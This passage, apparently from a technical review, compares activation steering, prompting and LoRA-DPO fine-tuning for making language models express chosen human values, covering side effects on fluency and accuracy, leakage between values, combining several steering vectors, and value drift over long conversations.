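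Ungated ConVA may have done so much damage partly because of how it calculates the push. It pushes the activations up to a fixed probe score, so text that doesn't express the value gets a larger push. If an astronomy question scores low for achievement, ConVA will steer it harder than a question about a promotion.

However, Yang and colleagues also ran ConVA without the gate, and scores fell by at most 1.6 points in their three models, compared with 20.4 points in Jin and colleagues' test. The two papers use almost the same probe thresholds, so these can't explain the difference. The models and exam subjects may matter, but the score didn't drop for LLaMA-2-13B, a larger model from the same family as Llama-2-7b-chat. The scoring may also differ. Some evaluators compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, while others look for a letter in the text it writes. A steered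 model that writes advice instead of a letter would fail the second kind of test even if it could identify the right answer. Neither paper describes its scoring, so it is uncertain how much ungated ConVA reduces general ability.

If the gate misses a relevant prompt, the user gets an unsteered answer, which weakens control of the value but doesn't damage the text. If it opens for an irrelevant prompt, the model may get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

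Even a fairly accurate gate can steer many irrelevant prompts, because most prompts have nothing to do with any one value. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts involve achievement, and that the gate opens for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. ConVA will then steer 45 relevant prompts and 95 irrelevant ones. Raising the gate's threshold would reduce the number of irrelevant prompts steered, but also leave more of the relevant ones unsteered.

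The threshold is also hard to set. Jin and colleagues used 0.6 for achievement, 0.2 for security and benevolence, and 0.007 for hedonism, so the classifier's scores evidently aren't comparable across values. A threshold as low as 0.007 leaves little room for error if real prompts differ from the ones used to set it. Once the gate opens, it doesn't prevent invented facts or leakage in the answer.

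### A broader test of side effects

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured many more side effects at once in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They used SteerScope, their 15-metric benchmark, to test 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The targets were general concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features, not human values. They did not test ConVA or NeVA, but they did test DiffMean, which subtracts average activations much as CAA does.

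One metric scores how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects: fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

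To combine the side effects, Yang, Jiang and colleagues divide the loss on each metric by the length of its scale and average the results:

composite side effect = (1/11) × sum of [(unsteered score − steered score) / length of scale]

For metrics where a lower score is better, such as bias, they reverse the subtraction. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its 0-to-2 scale, it contributes a loss of 0.2. A composite of 0.1 means an average loss of 10% of the scale. Because improvements count as negative losses, a gain in one ability can hide damage to another.

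For most methods with adjustable strength, a stronger target effect came with larger side effects. Every activation steering method that had a stronger target effect than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. Prompting here means placing a short instruction, written by another language model, before the user's request. A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, had a stronger target effect than prompting. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

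This result doesn't make prompting better for every purpose. A user who needs the strongest possible effect might accept A-PSR's side effects. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might find a steering method that beats prompting on both target effect and side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested this with a million random sets of weights for the 11 side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws no method beat prompting on both, for either model. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, that figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

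Methods that build a direction from average activations generally gave a worse balance between steering effect and text quality than methods that learn one through training. But in Abootorabi and colleagues' tests, methods based on activation differences produced the vectors that best followed Schwartz's circle. The vectors that best reflect how values relate to one another may therefore also damage the text more.

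Some weak pushes raised the 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU score, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance helped, the direction would not matter, so the concept being steered probably affected the score. The slight MMLU gains Yang and colleagues reported could have a similar cause, although chance is a simpler explanation.

Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the target is unrelated to safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) greatly reduced this effect by correcting the steering vector afterwards.

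### Unfamiliar prompts

Yang, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the side effects stay the same when the prompts are in another language. They chose each method's strength on English prompts, then gave the models translations into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for four methods in the 2-billion-parameter model, as changes from the unsteered model's score in the same language. Scores range from 0 to 2. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the target.

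| Method | Target gain, English | Target gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

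The target effect was almost the same in the other languages, but relevance and fluency often fell further than in English. DiffMean's losses in both more than doubled. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and nine lost more fluency. Some of the extra loss is expected, because a steering strength chosen for English may be too high for other languages. Still, a researcher who checks only the target value on new prompts could miss a serious decline in quality. The tests of ConVA and NeVA used short English questions, so their fluency scores may not hold for other kinds of prompt.

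SteerScope's figures are a less certain guide to how much steering toward a value would degrade a model's answers. All its single-site methods steer at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller Gemma model but only halfway through the larger one, so the smaller model's losses may partly reflect steering too late. Its training examples also bring in the target concept even where it doesn't fit the question, which makes answers less relevant. But a model steered toward security can favour the safer choice in a dilemma while staying on topic, so steering toward values may reduce relevance less than these results suggest.

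## Steering several values at once, and the alternatives of prompting and fine-tuning

A real user holds many values, and some conflict. Someone might care a lot about independence and success, somewhat less about looking after others, and hardly at all about tradition. To reflect this profile, a model has to favour several values at once without raising those the user cares little about. The obvious approach is to add the steering vectors for those several values together, and how well this works depends on the angles between the vectors.

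### Adding two vectors

Suppose the vectors for achievement and power each have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.6, and each value's probe points along its vector. In a stream of two numbers, the vectors could be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding either vector alone raises its own value's score by 1. Adding both gives (1.6, 0.8), which raises the achievement score by 1.6 and the power score by 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6. Each score rises 60% more than it would with its own vector alone, because each vector also raises the other value's score.

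If the vectors for two values have a cosine of c, adding both raises each score by 1 + c. Conflicting values have a negative cosine, so each score rises by less than 1. At a cosine of −0.6, for example, each rises by only 0.4. Exactly opposite vectors cancel and leave the model unsteered.

Gram-Schmidt, a standard procedure for making vectors perpendicular, removes the overlap. It leaves the first vector unchanged and subtracts from the second the part that lies along the first. With achievement first, only (0, 0.8) of the power vector remains. The total push is then (1, 0.8), which raises achievement by 1 and power by 1.24. With power first, power rises by 1 and achievement by 1.24.

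| Method | Achievement, cosine 0.6 | Power, cosine 0.6 | Achievement, cosine −0.6 | Power, cosine −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add both vectors | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gram-Schmidt, achievement first | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Gram-Schmidt, power first | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Solve for both scores together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the values conflict, their order determines which of them the model expresses. Stretching the shortened vector back to length 1 would change the second value's rise to 1.40 or 0.20, but the order would still matter.

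The last row avoids this by solving two equations, one for each required rise. For two vectors of length 1, the solution is their sum divided by 1 + c. Adding an equation that sets a third value's change to zero holds that value still. The drawback is that the more two values conflict, the harder the researcher has to push to raise both, and the greater the risk of damaging the text. The length of the push is √(2/(1 + c)), which is 1.1 for a cosine of 0.6, 2.2 for −0.6 and 4.5 for −0.9.

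All of this concerns probe scores at one layer. The VIAS results showed that even nearly perpendicular vectors may give little separate control over what a model writes, so exact probe scores would not guarantee that its answers express the intended mix of values.

### Matching a person's value profile

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on profiles from real people. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, rating how similar they were to the people it describes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh averaged each person's ratings for each of 19 values, then subtracted that person's overall average. Positive numbers in the resulting profile mark the values that matter more than average to that person. For the tests, they picked 152 profiles that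 differed as much as possible, with each value ranked highest in eight of them.

They also needed situations in which values conflict. Language models wrote scenarios for 132 pairs of values, with the two values in each pair taken from different higher-order groups, and a short answer for each side. Other models checked that both sides were defensible, which left 1,501 scenarios. In one, someone has won a funded six-month residency to make a series about street vendors, but their sister has newborn twins and three older neighbours rely on them for medication deliveries. Such conflicts are rare in ordinary use. Among 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, a classifier found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a conflict between values.

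For each scenario, a model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this rating by the user's score for the value and targets the two values with the highest products. For example, if a user scores 1.0 on self-direction, 1.2 on achievement and 0.1 on caring, and the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the targets are self-direction and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two because adding more vectors diluted each one's effect and made the text less coherent.

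They then tried three ways of favouring the targets:

- The prompt names and defines the two targets, and also lists up to two relevant values that the user ranks low.
- Activation steering adds the two values' vectors together in overlapping ranges of middle layers.
- LoRA-DPO is a form of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights alone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the adapter to make one answer in a pair more likely than the other. Each value has its own adapter, and the method combines two of them.

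A judge model rated how strongly each answer expressed each of the 19 values. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, counting only values relevant to the scenario. A second judge rated how well each answer's reasoning supported its advice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with profile, Llama-3.1-8B | Match with profile, Qwen3-8B | Logic, Llama-3.1-8B | Logic, Qwen3-8B |
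|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity in prompt | 0.13 | 0.08 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| All 19 values in prompt | 0.29 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 2.90 |
| Target values in prompt | 0.37 | 0.54 | 3.81 | 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.46 | 3.24 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.38 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 3.98 |
| Steering and target values in prompt | 0.48 | 0.54 | 3.16 | 2.74 |
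| LoRA-DPO and target values in prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 3.41 | 3.30 |

Steering alone did slightly worse than the targeted prompt in Llama and much worse in Qwen, and it lowered the logic score more in both models. In Llama, combining the two clearly improved the match, much as VIAS worked best with a values prompt. In Qwen, adding steering to the prompt left the match unchanged and lowered the logic score by three quarters of a point. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned steering less thoroughly for Qwen, so better settings might narrow the gap.

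The logic scores may exaggerate some of these losses. People rated answers from LoRA-DPO with the prompt at 3.88, compared with the judge's 3.41, but they were not asked to rate the steered answers. The published answers to the residency scenario suggest that steering does make answers worse. The steered Llama recommends taking the residency and discusses only career growth, without mentioning the neighbours or the twins. The prompted model also recommends the residency, but first considers the user's duties at home.

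Some users benefited less than others. With the best method, the match in Llama was 0.61 for people whose top value was preserving nature and 0.41 for those who put dominance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' cautious, prosocial tendencies make self-enhancement harder to express.

These results provide little evidence about leakage. If steering toward achievement also raised tradition in a scenario where tradition was irrelevant, the match with the profile would not change. If it raised a relevant value that the user ranks high, the match could improve. Poole and Jahanbakhsh count on some spillover, since they expect steering toward a value to also raise compatible neighbouring values and lower opposing ones. That suits a user whose values follow Schwartz's circle, but not one who cares about both achievement and benevolence.

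The training data probably causes some of this spillover. Each contrast pair matches an answer that expresses the target value with one from the other side of the same scenario, which usually expresses a value from a different group. An achievement vector made from answers that favour careers over families will contain some indifference to families as well as ambition. The same applies to the adapters, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on longer versions of the same pairs.

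### A separate answer for each value

Another way to handle conflicting values is to keep their vectors separate. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have a model write one answer steered toward each value, and a second model combines the answers. They aim for pluralism, meaning the final response should reflect several reasonable views instead of one.

VISPA chooses from a pool of 31 values that includes Schwartz's ten, cultural dimensions such as individualism, moral theories such as utilitarianism, and ideas such as honour and karma. It scores each value's relevance to the user's input with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another, and keeps the top six. For the question of whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, it chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The benchmark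 listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law, so VISPA's selection covered the moral side of the question better than the legal or environmental side.

Automatic selection increased coverage only slightly. On a benchmark of health dilemmas, the final responses covered an average of 36.7% of the listed values across six models, compared with 34.7% for six randomly chosen values and 36.3% for Schwartz's ten values. Selection made more difference when the aim was to match the spread of opinion in a population. The small gap in coverage could mean that answers steered toward different values resemble one another, or that the combining model supplies many of the considerations itself.

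Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of setting the steering vector, all applied in layers 10 to 25:

- Projection takes the difference in activations for each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, using principal component analysis. The strength is always 1.
- Averaging uses the mean difference, as CAA does, with a fixed strength for each value.
- Probe calibration is ConVA's method.

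The table shows their checks on the steered answers before the second model combines them.

| Vector set by | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Averaging | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Probe calibration | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |

Probe calibration produced almost no gibberish but the most repetition, which a fluency score that covers only grammar may miss. Averaging did worst overall, perhaps because the vector was added to 16 layers, whereas CAA normally steers one. The gibberish rate also varied by value. It was 10.6% for universalism and zero for spirituality, so a researcher who checks only a few values could miss the ones for which steering produces gibberish.

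Ethos is a method that prompts a model to play several roles. VISPA covered more values than Ethos in five of seven models, and Ethos covered more in the other two, both Qwen models. Across 100 scenarios, people judged VISPA's response more pluralistic in 55 and Ethos's in 15, with 30 ties. VISPA is slow. Selecting the values takes 6.6 seconds per input, and writing the six answers takes another 37 to 46 seconds on one graphics card.

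Keeping the answers separate prevents the vectors from overshooting or cancelling, but it doesn't stop each vector from leaking into other values. An answer steered toward achievement could still favour power, and the combining model would receive both values. Leakage matters less here than in a single steered answer, because the final response is meant to contain several values. If a user wants one recommendation that fits their profile, someone still has to decide how much weight each answer gets.

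### When the user pulls the other way

VISPA and the profile study evaluated single responses. *Model vs. User* tested steering over ten-turn conversations in which another language model played a user who pushed toward a value of its own. Each conversation set self-direction against security (for example, whether to leave a stable job) or universalism against power (for example, whether to share useful information with rival teams). The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B.

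The researchers compared a system prompt, CAA, and an adaptive version of each. The adaptive prompt adds a reminder when a judge model detects that the assistant is drifting from the target value, and adaptive CAA steers less when the activations already point toward that value. After each turn, a probe scored both values, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other to measure which value the assistant favoured.

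Without steering, all three models leaned toward self-direction and universalism. When the assistant's instructions or vector pulled one way and the user the other, the average score stayed on the side the model already favoured in 39 of 48 cases, whether the method or the user was pushing that way. In 24 of the 48, the method was pushing against both the model's leaning and the user, so it succeeded in at most nine of those. The test is demanding because a method could shift the score a long way toward security without taking it past the midpoint.

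Prompts often worked at first, but their effect faded. When a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction and the user wanted security, the score was 2.10 after the first turn but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn on. When Llama 8B was prompted to favour power, its responses had shifted to universalism by the seventh turn, even though the user also favoured power. CAA tended to hold its direction against the model's leaning better than prompts did, but in some directions the text became repetitive loops.

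The next table shows how coherence changed with CAA's strength when the user was pushing toward the same value as the steering. A judge model scored coherence from 0 to 100. Without steering, both models scored about 93.

| Model and target value | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, self-direction | 92.4 | 91.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 8B, security | 90.3 | 28.5 | 11.6 |
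| Llama 8B, universalism | 87.6 | 24.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 8B, power | 92.9 | 84.8 | 58.4 |
| Llama 70B, self-direction | 92.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Llama 70B, security | 92.7 | 79.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 70B, universalism | 91.2 | 68.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 70B, power | 92.2 | 91.7 | 65.3 |

The damage depends heavily on the direction of steering. Steering toward security uses the self-direction vector with its sign reversed, so both pushes are equally large, but at strength 4 one leaves Llama 8B fluent and the other destroys its fluency. Both Llama models also broke down when steered toward universalism, which they already favoured, so pushing against a model's leaning can't be the whole explanation. One possible explanation is that the models' usual activations lie nearer one end of the range in which the later layers work well.

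Stronger steering didn't reliably produce a larger effect. Raising the strength from 4 to 5 when steering Llama 8B toward security moved the average score only from −0.33 to −0.35, while coherence fell by more than half. Strength 4 was the lowest setting at which the researchers saw a clear effect in the Llama models, so for some targets there may be hardly any strengths that have a clear effect and keep the text coherent. The adaptive version of CAA raised coherence from 28.5 to 74.1 at strength 4 toward security, but its coherence at strength 5 was only 40.5.

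The probe in these tests could score all ten of Schwartz's values, but the published results give only the difference between two of them. They therefore can't show whether steering toward security also affected tradition or conformity, or whether such leakage builds up over a conversation.

### Whether prompts and fine-tuning leak

Early evidence suggested that prompts controlled individual values poorly. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, gave models a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and added the name of one value to the prompt. If the models understood the names as intended, adding "universalism" should have changed answers about universalism more than adding the names of other values did. Instead, unrelated names influenced answers more than the relevant one. The study tested single words on models that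 are now old, so it shows little about prompts that define a value and explain how to apply it.

*Value Portrait* and the work of Rozen and colleagues both showed that fuller prompts move other values along with the intended one. A prompt can therefore cause spillover without a steering vector, through what the model has learned about people who hold the intended value.

The best evidence that prompting can change the targeted values without moving others comes from a small human study by Poole and Jahanbakhsh. Fifty-one people rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly 510 answers expressed various values, without knowing which values the prompt had targeted.

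| Values rated | No personalisation | Target values in prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The target values rose and the others stayed the same on average, as they would with good isolation. But a rise in one value and a fall in another can cancel out in an average, and the model was prompted to give some relevant values less priority. The rise in the targets was also small, so leakage proportional to it would be hard to detect with this many ratings.

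Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not repeat this study for steering or LoRA-DPO. Yang and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models but did not report leakage in them. Fine-tuning could also cause leakage, because training on answers that express two values together can strengthen both.

### The three approaches compared

The next table compares the approaches. The figures for target effect and loss of logic come from the profile study and cover each method on its own, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen3-8B second. The entries on strength and long conversations come from *Model vs. User*. "Not measured" means that none of the studies described here measured it.

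| | Prompting | Activation steering | LoRA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect (match with profile) | 0.37, 0.54 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.38, 0.25 |
| Isolation | Other values unchanged on average in one human study, but spillover in questionnaire tests | Not measured in the profile study; leakage with ConVA and NeVA elsewhere | Not measured |
| Cost in logic, points out of 5 | 0.18, 0.59 | 0.54, 0.84 | 0.30, 0.09 |
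| Preparation for each value | A definition | About 137 contrast pairs | About 137 contrast pairs and a trained adapter |
| Control over strength | Not measured | Adjustable, but more strength did not reliably add effect | Not measured |
| Ten-turn conversations | Fluent, but the effect often fades | Fades less, but can collapse into loops | Not measured |

A targeted prompt is the natural first choice for matching a user's profile. It needs no access to the model's internals, and anyone can rewrite it for the next user. In both models, it also matched the profile better than steering did, with less loss in logic. SteerScope's broader tests of side effects also support prompting first. Steering is more attractive when a prompt alone is too weak, as it was in Llama.

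Poole and Jahanbakhsh could calculate the missing isolation figures without generating any new text. The judge in the profile study has already rated all 19 values in every answer, so they would only need to compare the changes in chosen and unchosen values across all three approaches.
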